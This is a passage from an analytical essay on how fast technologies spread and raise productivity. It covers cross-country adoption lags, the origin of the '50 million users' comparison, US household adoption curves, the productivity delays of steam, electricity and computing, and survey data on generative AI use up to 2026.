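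Some estimates seem to reflect when the statistics begin rather than when the technology arrived. For tractors, at least half of the estimated lags are 69 years, which puts arrival in 1961, although many of these countries had tractors well before then. The standard farm statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization begin in 1961, and the median lag for fertilizer also implies arrival that year. These estimates appear to be the latest the model allows, because its equation includes ln(t − T), which is undefined unless the arrival year T comes before the first year of data.

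The newest technologies show signs of the same problem. Their median lags imply arrival in 2000 for 2G and 2012 for 4G, the years when the data for each begin.

#### Coverage and use

The data for 2G, 3G and 4G include everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone, so the 135% figure for 4G measures how far companies have extended their networks. The older data on cellphones are based on the number of users, and show an average intensity of only 43%.

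The study's most hopeful finding may simply reflect a switch from measuring use to measuring coverage. Among technologies invented before 1990, developing economies fell further behind in intensity with each later invention, by about 0.3% a year. Among those invented after 1990, they gained 1.2% a year. Fink and colleagues suggest that digital technologies may be closing the gap, but the only post-1990 technologies in the study are 2G, 3G and 4G, which are measured by coverage.

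#### Delays too long to observe

Right-censoring hides any delay that runs past the end of the data. The newest series end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 can't show a lag of more than about 14 years, and countries that still lack it are left out of the average. If the true lags for such a technology were spread evenly from zero to 40 years, researchers in 2023 would see only those under 14 and would calculate an average of seven years instead of the true 20.

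The actual limit is probably much lower, because it takes several years of data to see a curve bend. Comin and Hobijn used only series with more than ten annual figures. If Fink and colleagues kept that rule, a country's 4G data would have to start by 2013, so no lag could exceed about four years. Four years is also the 99th percentile of their 4G estimates. The two-year average lag is therefore almost no evidence that 4G spread faster than earlier technologies.

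The rule also affects the internet, since Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, which limits the measured lags to about ten years. But we know roughly what the missing cases look like. Eritrea, the last African country to connect, did so in 2000, 17 years after the starting date of 1983. Even the slowest countries got the internet sooner after its starting date than the average country got the telephone.

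Censoring can't explain the whole decline. Steelmakers began using oxygen furnaces around 1950 and surgeons began transplanting kidneys in 1954, which left decades for long lags to show up, yet the average lag for each technology is 14 years. Only 35 countries have usable estimates for oxygen furnaces and only 24 for kidney transplants, so this is not a fair sample of the world. Still, it is safe to conclude that lags fell a great deal between the early nineteenth century and the 1970s. It is much less certain that they have kept falling since then.

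#### What counts as the invention

A lag also depends on its start date, and these studies start from different kinds of event. They date ships from a patent, cars from Gottlieb Daimler's first vehicle with an internal combustion engine, and solar power from a laboratory device. But they date the three mobile generations from their commercial launch, after years of development. This later start shortens the measured lags for the newest technologies, which exaggerates the decline in lags over time.

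The starting date for the internet is 1983, when its networks adopted a common set of rules for exchanging data. Counting from the first ARPANET message in 1969 would raise the average lag from six years to 20. For cellphones, the starting date is 1973, the year of the first call from a portable handset. Counting from 1979, when the first commercial cellular network opened in Tokyo, would cut the lag from 14 years to eight.

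### Solar power and electric cars

Solar power and electric cars are the main exceptions to the trend. Given their invention dates, the world equation predicts a lag of about 17 years for solar power and 14 for electric cars, but the estimated lags are 56 and 37 years. Personal computers, which have the same invention date as electric cars in the study, fit the prediction almost exactly.

Bell Labs made its silicon solar cell in 1954, and by 1958 solar cells had a practical use on a satellite. Satellites have no access to a power line, so engineers would pay a very high price for a light, lasting source of electricity. On the ground, solar panels had to compete with coal, gas and hydroelectric plants that supplied electricity for far less. The study measures solar power by national electricity generation. Its 56-year lag, which puts average arrival around 2010, is therefore mostly the time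 it took for panels to become cheap enough to compete, with help from subsidies.

The figure for electric cars is weaker evidence. Nearly all the estimates fall between 36 and 38 years, which puts arrival between 2009 and 2011, just as the data begin. The start date is also odd, because Fink and colleagues count from a General Motors prototype shown in 1973, although electric cars were a common sight in American cities around 1900. The lag would be 120 years if counted from 1890 and two years if counted from the Tesla Roadster of 2008. Earlier attempts all failed to displace gasoline cars, so we can still conclude that electric cars took a long time to catch on.

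Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, ease of expansion and government policy explain why solar power and electric cars arrived so much later than digital technologies. Competition from older technology seems at least as important. The internet let people do things they could not do before, and it first reached most homes over existing telephone lines. An electric car does much the same job as a gasoline car, and early buyers had to accept a higher price, a shorter range and few places to charge.

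AI could follow either pattern, depending on the equipment each application requires. A chatbot requires little more than a phone and an internet connection. Driverless trucks and factory robots have to replace equipment that still works, and the owners of that equipment will compare the cost of switching with the cost of keeping what they have.

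## Adoption in American households

A technology can take decades to reach most homes after it first arrives in a country. The United States has unusually long records of this spread, usually charted with one line per technology showing the percentage of households that had it each year. The lines for electricity and the telephone rise slowly through the first half of the twentieth century, while the later lines for microwave ovens and cellphones are much steeper. Nicholas Felton drew a well-known version of this chart for The New York Times in 2008.

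The lines look more reliable than the data behind them. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017), a similar chart that runs from 1860 to 2019, combines more than a dozen sources, including economic histories, television ratings and opinion surveys. For refrigerators, washing machines and four other appliances, it switches from one set of estimates to another in 1992. Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*, note that the US census covered only a few appliances, every ten years and with some gaps.

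In *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), the research group Epoch AI fitted trend lines to Felton's data. The time to reach 70% of households fell from about 40 years for technologies of 1900 to about 17 years for those of 2000. The time to reach 10% hardly changed.

These lines include only technologies that had reached 70% by 2005, when the data end. That rule excluded the internet and products most people never wanted, such as waffle irons. Epoch acknowledges the selection bias but says it doesn't substantially change the conclusions.

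Including only technologies that reached 70% by 2005 could matter a great deal, though, because it causes the same right-censoring as in the cross-country data. A technology introduced in 1900 had 105 years to reach 70%, but one introduced in 1980 could get into the data only if it took 25 years or less. The average delay would therefore seem to shrink even if technologies were spreading no faster. The 17-year figure for 2000 comes from extending a line fitted to older technologies. It can't be an observation, because a technology introduced that year had only five years to reach 70%.

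Even a slow technology could usually reach 10% by 2005, so the cutoff matters less for that measure, and Epoch found no decline in it. Some of the decline in the time to 70% is real, because microwave ovens and videocassette recorders reached most homes far sooner than the telephone, which took about six decades. But the fitted line probably overstates that decline.

### Fifty million users

A simpler version of the argument compares how long each medium took to reach 50 million people: 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the internet. These numbers became famous through *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, which the US Commerce Department published in April 1998. The report's starting points were already inconsistent, because it counted the years radio had been "in existence" but counted the internet only from when it opened to the general public.

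In *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), Gisle Hannemyr traced the numbers to a graph in a 1997 Morgan Stanley report on internet retailing, the earliest example he found. The graph shows radio starting in 1922 and reaching about 50 million users in 1960, which is evidently where the 38 years come from. Many readers must have assumed, wrongly, that the count began with Marconi's experiments.

The larger error was in the number of users. Fifty million people would have been only 28% of the US population in 1960, when nearly every home had a radio. Hannemyr puts the true figure for that year at 149 million. He could not explain the discrepancy, but the graph seems to show households rather than people. The United States had about 53 million households in 1960. Almost all had a radio and nearly nine in ten had a television, which roughly matches the graph's 50 million radio users and 45 million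 television users. If so, the famous comparison was between households with a radio and individual internet users.

The Commerce Department report, by Margherio and colleagues, also moved the internet's start from 1994 to 1993, when the Mosaic web browser came out, and put the 50 million mark in 1997. It used worldwide figures for the internet but American figures for radio and television. The mismatch made little difference, because the report also gives a figure of up to 62 million American internet users by 1997.

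Other writers soon copied the numbers. *Internet Info for Real People* (1998), a column in the Connecticut newspaper The Newtown Bee, reprinted them within a month. A report for the European Commission repeated them without credit in October 1998. The following January, a supplement to the British newspaper The Observer changed them to about 37 years for radio, 15 for television and just over three for the World Wide Web. A group of academics then cited The Observer and added that the users were "world-wide". A financial newsletter quoted a Goldman Sachs report as applying the original three numbers to Asia alone. By January 2001 Hannemyr and his helpers had found several hundred examples, which credited more than a dozen people in total.

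### The recount

In his own estimates for the United States, Hannemyr started each count when people had largely settled on what the technology was for. He chose 1878 for the telephone, when an exchange in New Haven, Connecticut, first let subscribers call one another. Before that, some people had thought of the telephone as a way to listen to concerts. He chose 1920 for radio, when the first commercial broadcasting station opened; 1945 for television, when manufacturers could make sets again after the war; and 1989 for the internet, when companies began selling access to the public.

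| Years after start | Telephone (millions of users) | Radio | Television | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 17 | 16 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 56 | 80 | 79 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 86 | 142 | – |
| 45 | 59 | – | – | – |

The telephone took about 43 years to reach 50 million people, while radio, television and the internet each took less than ten. But the internet had a larger population to draw on. After ten years, it had reached only about 28% of Americans, compared with about 45% for radio and about 48% for television.

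These estimates are rough. Hannemyr multiplied the number of households with each technology by the average household size, so everyone in a home with an internet connection counts as a user. This overstates internet use more than radio use, because a whole family was more likely to listen to the radio than to go online, but the method also misses people who used the internet only at work or school. The television figure looks too low, since 59% of American households already had a set in 1954, according to Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* (2014).

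### Choosing a start date

Hannemyr's start dates are reasonable, but others are defensible too. The internet already had about 400,000 American users in 1989, while radio had almost none in 1920. In 1994 and 1995, online services such as CompuServe and America Online also connected their roughly 8 million existing subscribers to the internet. Both facts make the internet's spread look faster than it was.

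But the internet of 1989 had no web and was difficult for most people to use. Mosaic arguably gave ordinary people a reason to want the internet, as the first broadcasting stations had done for radio, which would justify starting the count in 1993. The count for television could start in 1941, when US regulators approved a technical standard, but it would then include four years in which the war kept television out of homes. Regulators also stopped approving new stations for four years from 1948 because stations' signals were interfering with one another.

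By interpolation between Hannemyr's figures, radio reached 50 million Americans around 1929, television around 1953 and the internet around 1997. The table shows how long each took to reach that number from an early demonstration and from its opening to the public. The early demonstrations are Oliver Lodge's wireless telegraph, John Logie Baird's television and the first ARPANET message.

| Technology | Years from early demonstration | Years from opening to the public |
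|---|---|---|
| Radio | 35 (from 1894) | 9 (from 1920) |
| Television | 27 (from 1926) | 8 (from 1945) |
| Internet | 28 (from 1969) | 8 (from 1989) or 4 (from 1993) |

The internet was faster than television only if its count begins with Mosaic. Even then, about 5 million Americans were already online.

Mixing dates from the two columns can produce almost any trend. Gizmodo criticized a 2014 chart on the news site Vox for doing this. The chart dated radio to 1897 and television to 1926, long before the public could buy either, but dated the mobile phone to 1983 and the internet to 1991, when they were becoming commercially available. Vox later replaced the data.

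Measuring how long ownership takes to rise from one level to another avoids the need for invention dates. Television went from 8% of American homes in 1950 to 59% in 1954. Refrigerators went from 8% to 44% over the 1930s, and electricity went from 8% in 1907 to 68% in 1929. Gizmodo concludes that television spread faster than the internet.

This method also has a drawback, since it leaves out the slow early years. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) found that new household products tend to have a distinct takeoff, when sales jump by more than 400% on average. Counting from around the takeoff makes almost any successful product look fast. The method is still the fairest way to compare products, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the whole time from invention to wide use.

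### Acceleration across many products

*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) fitted logistic curves to 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. In the logistic formula, b, which sets the speed, doubled from about 0.32 to about 0.64.

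That is a large change, and inconsistent invention dates can't explain it. But almost all the variation in speed disappeared once Van den Bulte accounted for purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of products on sale. No trend over time remained. Americans in 1980 took up new products faster largely because they had more money and the products were different, so they need not have become keener on novelty.

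The size of the change is also uncertain because it depends on estimated ceilings. When a product has a short record, the fitted curve tends to level off too soon, which makes the product seem to approach its ceiling faster than it does. Recent products usually have the shortest records, so this error can look like acceleration.

*Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* (Sood and Van den Bulte, 2016) reviewed the earlier research and found "no compelling evidence yet of broad diffusion acceleration". Many studies had used the first year of available data as the launch date, which makes later growth look faster than it was. The right date was unclear even for familiar products. Three studies of microwave ovens in the United States used launch dates up to 11 years apart.

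Their own study covers 15 products in 86 countries from 1977 to 2010. It measures how long each product took to go from 1% of a country's households to 10% and to 50%, without estimating a ceiling. For each year, they calculated the fraction of products still below a given level that reached it that year. This kept slow products in the calculation, which greatly reduces the right-censoring problem that affects Epoch's fit.

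Products became more likely to reach 10% and 50% adoption as the years went by, with a larger increase for 50%. But the products were also getting older, and on an S-curve growth speeds up for a while with age. Once Sood and Van den Bulte allowed for the time since each product passed 1%, the acceleration to 10% disappeared. When they instead grouped products by the year they passed 1%, they found only weak evidence that later ones reached 50% sooner. These results cover the whole world rather than just the United States, but they agree with Epoch's finding that early adoption has not sped up much.

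### Why some products spread faster

High prices can delay a product's adoption for decades after it is ready for sale. In early 1951 the average refrigerator in Britain cost £72.50, or about nine weeks' wages for a male manual worker. British governments made refrigerators even harder to afford by raising sales taxes and tightening credit rules whenever they wanted to hold down consumer spending. Refrigerators were no newer in Britain than in America, yet only about 8% of respondents had one in a 1953 British survey that Scott and Pavlisa analyzed. In America, 44% of households had one by the end of the 1930s. British ownership of major appliances rose faster in the 1970s, when lower sales taxes made them much cheaper.

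A new product also spreads faster if it can use equipment that people already have, as television did with household wiring. Farms were expensive to wire because they were far apart, so in 1929 electricity had reached 85% of non-farm homes but only 68% of all American homes. The internet ran over existing telephone lines but also required a computer, which just under 60% of American households still lacked around the beginning of 1998.

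Radio, television and cellphones spread faster than other products in Van den Bulte's data, even though all three depended on expensive networks of transmitters. His comparison starts when 5% of households had the product. By then companies had built much of the network, so most of the delay had already passed. This helps explain how television could take 27 years to get from Baird's demonstration to 50 million Americans, yet reach half the country's homes in about four years.

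*Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (Bowden and Offer, 1994) found that appliances for housework had spread more slowly than those for entertainment in the United States and Britain since the 1920s. Housework appliances did not shorten working hours in the home until television began to take up much of people's time. Entertainment devices improved quickly and got cheaper, and families gave them priority when buying appliances.

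Scott and Pavlisa suggest two reasons for this preference. People value an hour of entertainment more than an hour saved on chores, and a television entertains the whole family while a washing machine mainly helps whoever does the washing. This was usually the wife, and her husband often earned most of the money. In the 1953 survey, an extra £10 of a wife's earnings was associated with about twice the increase in the chance of owning a washing machine or refrigerator as an extra £10 of her husband's. This fits the idea that wives wanted these machines more but had less say. However, Scott and Pavlisa found no significant relationship between ownership and the wife's earnings relative to her husband's, though missing answers had greatly reduced the sample.

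The newer lines on the American household chart are steeper partly because the products shifted from housework toward leisure. The older lines include electricity, stoves and washing machines, while many of the newer ones are for electronics. Rising incomes over the same period probably sped up the adoption of electronics in particular. Sood and Van den Bulte found that rising incomes went with faster growth in ownership of electronics and telephones, but not of home appliances.

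Counted fairly, adoption has sped up somewhat, but much less than the claim about 50 million users implies. The best evidence is Van den Bulte's estimate that the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling took half as long for a product of 1980 as for one of 1946. Most of that speedup came from higher incomes and a different mix of products. There is little sign that products now reach their first 10% of households any sooner after launch. A cheap product that runs on equipment people already own can still spread much faster than average. ChatGPT is the clearest case. In just under two years, 10% of Americans were using it weekly, while Epoch's trend would predict eight years to reach 10% of households.

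## The delay between adoption and economic change

A technology can be in wide use for years before it noticeably raises output per hour worked. Economists have studied this productivity lag mainly in three cases: steam in Britain, and electricity and computing in the United States. They estimate each technology's contribution with growth accounting, which starts from this equation:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

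Total factor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it rises when people produce more with the same workers and equipment. A new technology can raise capital per worker, as firms give workers more of the new equipment, and total factor productivity, as manufacturers learn to make that equipment more cheaply. Users may also find better ways to organize their work around the technology, which brings further gains that economists call spillovers.

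### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70.

The early figures are tiny because steam was a tiny part of the economy. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1800 and 1830, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income. Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 percentage points a year.

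| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 |

Steam power got no cheaper between 1800 and 1830, and many users did better with a water wheel. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but they needed stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, used these engines early in the century, but they were not profitable in textile mills until the 1840s. Railways, which began to spread after 1830, supplied about two-thirds of steam's economic contribution at its peak.

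An earlier version of Crafts's *Steam as a general purpose technology* puts the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, and the published version (Crafts 2004) puts the peak effect about a hundred years after it. Both figures fit a peak in 1850–70, a period that began about 80 years after Watt's patent and ended about a hundred years after it. Neither version counts spillovers, but Crafts thinks they would only strengthen the case for a late effect, because inventors had designed the famous textile machines of the eighteenth century for other kinds of power.

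### Electricity in American factories

Thomas Edison built power stations in London and New York in 1881 and was selling electricity within a year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* But electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899. The share reached 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories switched to electric motors in stages. At first, owners usually replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s, some began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, so they could shut down one department while another worked. Putting a separate motor on every machine, called unit drive, became the most common method only around the 1920s.

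Giving each group of machines its own motor typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was usually only 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Redesigning factories mattered far more. With no belts overhead, cranes could move heavy parts anywhere. A breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. Ceilings no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so firms could build light, single-story plants in which materials moved steadily from one step to the next.

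In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Manufacturers with disappointing results may have been less likely to report them, but the figures explain why engineers stopped focusing on coal costs when they debated electric drive.

#### Why it took 40 years

Factories first needed cheap electricity. In 1909 they still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Steam turbines and long-distance power lines then let utilities cut prices, and by 1919 purchased electricity ran 57% of motor capacity.

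Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had built to run from belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow pace of electrification largely to old factories that still worked. These were already paid for, so building a new one made sense only if the expected savings covered its full cost. Many firms therefore added electric motors to their existing buildings and got the full benefit only when they built new plants in the 1920s.

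Employers at the new plants also wanted different workers, people who could read instructions, learn a series of new routines and perform them reliably. American high schools had expanded in the preceding decades, which made such workers easier to find.

#### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright had compared industries by how far they adopted unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) uses their result to attribute 2.4 percentage points of the annual growth, a little under half, to unit drive.

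Labor also became more expensive as factories adopted electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganize work, and David and Wright argue that electrification and expensive labor reinforced each other. The surge in productivity may also have been smaller than the productivity figures imply, since they rest on data that John Kendrick published in 1961. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) uses newer data and finds lower productivity growth for 1899–1941.

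Other countries had similar but smaller surges. Manufacturing productivity growth in Britain rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. In Japan it rose from 2.2% in 1908–20 to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2%. Japan started later but had moved further toward electric power than the United States by 1930, partly because it could adopt technology that others had already developed.

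#### Evidence of faster gains

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the idea that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. They compared industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. They checked whether the gap grew faster within 70 kilometers of an early hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper.

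Fiszbein and colleagues found that being near hydropower raised output per worker more in industries that used more energy, an effect already visible by 1900. By 1920, the difference between an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use and one at the 25th was about 10%. Factories near hydropower also bought more equipment and changed their mix of workers within about ten years. When the researchers compared industries without accounting for location, they found the familiar long delay between adoption and productivity gains.

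This suggests that much of the national delay came from waiting for cheap power. Slow learning could still have contributed, because the early gains near hydropower may have been small compared with what factories achieved after a full redesign. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) supports the link between electricity and productivity with records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Those that electrified raised productivity and output relative to those that did not, with mixed effects on their workers.

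### Computing and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Businesses had been able to buy computers since 1951, yet American productivity growth had slowed in the 1970s. Paul David, an economic historian, replied in 1990 that factories had once been full of electric motors without becoming much more productive.

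American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in 1991–95 and 2.4% a year in 1996–2001. In the growth accounts that Crafts reproduces, computers, software and telecommunications equipment explain essentially all of the faster growth. But about two-fifths of their contribution in the later period came from making computers and chips more efficiently. Growth accounting calculates the rest by assuming that equipment adds as much to output as it earns, so the result isn't independent evidence that computers made office workers more productive.

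Crafts argues that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon. Computing equipment accounted for only 3.3% of income in American business between 1974 and 1990, so even very fast improvement in computers could not have transformed total output. He accepts that Solow had a point about spillovers. One study of American industries from 1974 to 1991 found no detectable effect of computer investment on total factor productivity growth.

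The faster growth did not last. Syverson (2022) notes in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A temporary burst is not unusual. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised growth only while it was spreading. Once everyone had electric light, output per hour stayed higher, but electric light no longer made it rise.

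### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be a measurement error. A firm that installs computers also has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and adapt its software. National accounts count the computers as investment but miss much of this other work, even though it has lasting value. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show in a formal model that measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

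Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years it takes ten of them off production to redesign its procedures. This costs $2 million in lost output, and we assume the new procedures are worth the same amount. Then all 100 return to production and make 15% more than at the start. We also assume that the $2 million has to earn 20% a year, or $0.4 million, to cover its cost.

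| Stage | Goods produced per year | New procedures created per year | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Redesign | $9 million | $1 million | 90 | 100 |
| After | $11.5 million | 0 | 115 | 111 |

During the redesign, official statistics omit $1 million of useful work a year, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. Afterward, they count the whole improvement as productivity growth, although $0.4 million of it is the return on that earlier work. Measured productivity rises by 28% between the last two stages, while corrected productivity rises by 11%. The measurement error goes from zero to -10% and then to +4%, and this dip and rise give the J-curve its name.

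Nobody can observe the hidden investment directly, so *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) infers it from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than the cost of the equipment it bought, the paper treats the difference as the value of things like training and new procedures. It estimates that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure, after adjusting for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software. But share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' hopes, so this method could find hidden assets that do not exist.

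The correction explains little of the slowdown after 2004. An earlier summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it widened by only about 0.3% a year over the next 13 years, while growth in American output per hour roughly halved. The gap was still widening in 2017, so official figures were still understating growth and the later part of the J-curve had not arrived.

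The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology for weak early productivity figures. But a disappointing technology would also produce weak figures, so they are not evidence of a coming boom.

### Whether the delay has shortened

Crafts's 2001 paper presents figures for all three technologies in the same format. The steam figures are older estimates than those given above. The last column compares each contribution with growth in output per person at the time.

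| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) | Relative to growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computing, US | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
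| Computing, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

Even before Solow's remark, computing was adding more to growth each year than steam ever had. Some of the difference arises because the computing figures allow for improvements in quality and the older ones mostly don't. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to computing's contribution. Without it, computing before 1995 would still be far ahead of steam but about level with electricity. Computing's lead over steam is smaller in the last column, which shows shares of growth in output per person. Computing contributed 30% in 1974–90, compared with 24% for steam in the early railway age.

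Whether the delay has shortened depends on which start date is used. In the next table, each delay ends roughly when the large gains began: 1850 for steam, 1920 for electricity and 1995 for computing.

| Technology | Years from an early working machine | Years from a later commercial or technical landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | 138 (Newcomen's engine, 1712) | 81 (Watt's patent, 1769) |
| Electricity | 89 (Faraday's generator, 1831) | 38 (Edison's sale of power, 1882) |
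| Computing | 50 (ENIAC, 1945) | 44 (first commercial computers, 1951) or 24 (microprocessor, 1971) |

The delay gets shorter with each technology when measured from early machines, but it was slightly longer for computing than for electricity when measured from the first commercial products. The end dates are also debatable. Electricity was producing economic gains near hydropower by 1900, less than 20 years after Edison began selling it, and computing's economic contribution was already substantial in the 1970s and 1980s.

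The delay was very probably shorter for computing than for steam, because it is shorter whichever start date in the table is used. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, particularly when economists chose them because they turned out to be important. The record has therefore led to different expectations for AI. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) suggests that AI's effects may arrive sooner than those of earlier technologies, while Baily and colleagues stress how long such changes have usually taken.

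### Wages, farms and voting

Higher output doesn't necessarily raise wages at the same time. In Britain, output per worker rose during the early Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated for about half a century, a period historians call Engels' pause. Mechanized weaving ruined many hand-loom weavers in Manchester, and some worked 18 hours a day as their pay collapsed, according to Kishtainy. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only around the mid-nineteenth century.

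Electricity changed rural life in ways that factory statistics could not measure. Only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line in the mid-1930s, half a century after Edison's first stations. The federal government then began lending money to farmers' cooperatives to build lines, and more than nine in ten farms had power by the mid-1950s. Electric pumps spared families from carrying water, and farmers could milk cows by machine and keep the milk cold.

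Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini (2020) compared rural American counties that got access to the power grid at different times between 1930 and 1960. They found that electricity increased farm employment, the farm population and rural property values, but at first did little for other local businesses. Counties that got it early kept growing faster for decades after the whole country had power. The rise in property values suggests that people would pay to live where there was electricity, whether or not it raised their measured output. Lewis also linked rural electrification to lower infant mortality.

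The effects on women's work are less clear. Daniela Vidart found that electricity raised the return to education for younger women, but Fiszbein and colleagues saw no such effect in manufacturing. They suggest that the new jobs for women may have been mostly in services.

Television had a measurable effect on turnout in American elections. It reached different parts of the country at different times, partly because of World War II and a later halt on new stations, so Matthew Gentzkow was able to compare turnout in places that got it earlier and later in a 2006 study. In midterm congressional elections, turnout fell by about two percentage points for each decade that an area had television. Gentzkow estimated that television accounted for between a quarter and a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s.

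Cities that got television early differed from places that got it late, so the result depends on how well Gentzkow accounted for those differences. The result is more believable because there is a likely mechanism for it. Once television arrived, people read newspapers and listened to the radio much less, and they knew less about politics. Turnout fell most in elections that newspapers covered heavily and television mostly ignored.

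## Surveys and usage data on AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has been in wide public use only since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If it follows the pattern of electricity or computing, most of its effect on productivity is still to come. Its spread is easier to study than its effect on productivity, because economists began surveying users within two years of ChatGPT's release.

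### A national survey

The best evidence on American use comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They surveyed more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024, and have repeated the survey every quarter since. They adapted their main question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", from a 1984 government survey that asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. Another question covered use outside work.

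People who join online survey panels may be keener on technology than other people. The Pew Research Center avoided this problem by choosing people from a list of postal addresses and including some who had no internet access. In February 2024 it found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues got 29% at least six months later, so their panel does not seem unusually keen on technology.

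In the economists' first survey results, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI for some purpose. Their St. Louis Fed blog post, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), reports that the internet took about five years to reach a similar level and the personal computer (PC) about 12, counting from the first mass-market version of each. AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 34% of people used generative AI outside work, compared with 5% for the PC three years after IBM launched its first model. Use at work was similar, at 27% for AI and 25% for the PC.

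Cost probably explains much of the difference. A home computer was expensive, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. People will try a free product even if they expect little from it, so the same adoption rate is weaker evidence of usefulness for AI than for the PC.

Later versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45%. In an October 2025 draft, Bick and colleagues still called adoption at work "as fast as" the PC's. The journal version, published in 2026, changed this to "faster than", although its summary gives the same adoption figures as the draft.

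The table shows the revised results, from the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Quarter | Adults using it for any purpose | Employed adults using it for work |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
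| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

Bick and colleagues reported 54.6% for August 2025 in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The 62% for May 2026 also appears in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which compiles results from several surveys.

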